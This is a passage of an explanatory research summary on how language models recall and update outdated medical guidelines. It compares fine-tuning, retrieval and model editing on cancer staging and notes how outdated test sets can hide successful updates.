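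The models did steadily worse on newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the knowledge cutoff, probably because fewer pages discuss the recent ones. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) reports a similar decline on questions from medical reviews. It also reports that all eight models tested had memorized outdated answers.

Models were even worse at recalling what a guideline used to recommend. When Guan and colleagues asked for the advice in a named older edition, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current advice. The researchers also asked about the same recommendations for every year from 2000 to 2026, and GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new at the right time in only 3.6% of cases.

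Search tools had mixed results. In a separate run, GPT-5's accuracy on current advice was 79.7% without tools, 85.3% with the ToolUniverse toolkit and 76.6% with another, Biomni. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but still answered wrongly, which Guan and colleagues attribute to a conflict between that guideline and other documents from a web search.

### When the model has the right guideline

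A model can answer incorrectly even when it is given the right text. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models an old recommendation and the relevant passage from the new guideline, and used GPT-5 to grade the answers. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the changes, but only 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct and 77.9% included the whole change. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%.

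Most of these failures left out details or misstated the strength of the advice or which patients it applied to. Only 5.9% of Qwen's answers kept outdated content. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence lowered that share to 4.3% but didn't significantly increase the share of complete answers. Qwen included the whole change most often for removals like the EAU's (72.0% of cases) and least often when new advice replaced old advice (41.1%).

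Two clinicians checked 300 answers and judged 144 of them incomplete. An incomplete answer can still be safe, but 61 of these were clinically wrong. The review was also a check on GPT-5, which had helped to build and grade the test. The clinicians agreed with its grades in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the question.

Huang and colleagues compared fine-tuning, retrieval and editing on the same cancer guidelines. They wrote 2,530 training items about recommendations that Qwen3-4B had got wrong. In the best format, several patient cases shared one list of possible answers, so the model had to work out which advice applied to which patient. The main test was to determine the cancer stage in 1,992 cases from US registry data. HealthBench Professional, which uses real conversations with clinicians, measured broader medical ability.

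| Model | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no update | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuned on shared-answer questions | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Fine-tuned on short-answer questions | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| Editing with RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| Editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |
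| MediTron-70B, no update | 58.1% | 49.5% | 0.262 |

Fine-tuning worked best by a clear margin, and the two editing methods severely damaged the model's broader ability. The result for retrieval is less conclusive because the system was simple, retrieving only three passages per question, and the model was small. Claude Opus 4.6 got 67.3% of the stages right without any update, so a hospital might gain more from using a stronger model than from updating a weak one. MediTron-70B, whose guidelines date from 2023 or earlier, did only slightly better than a general model with 4 billion parameters.

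Outdated tests can also make a successful update look like a failure. Huang and colleagues tested their models on an older set of questions about liver and lung cancer. For liver cancer, 92.2% of the answers still matched current guidelines, and the best fine-tuned model's score rose from 63.1% to 82.1%. For lung cancer, only 43.8% of the answers still matched, and the model's score fell from 32.7% to 23.2%.
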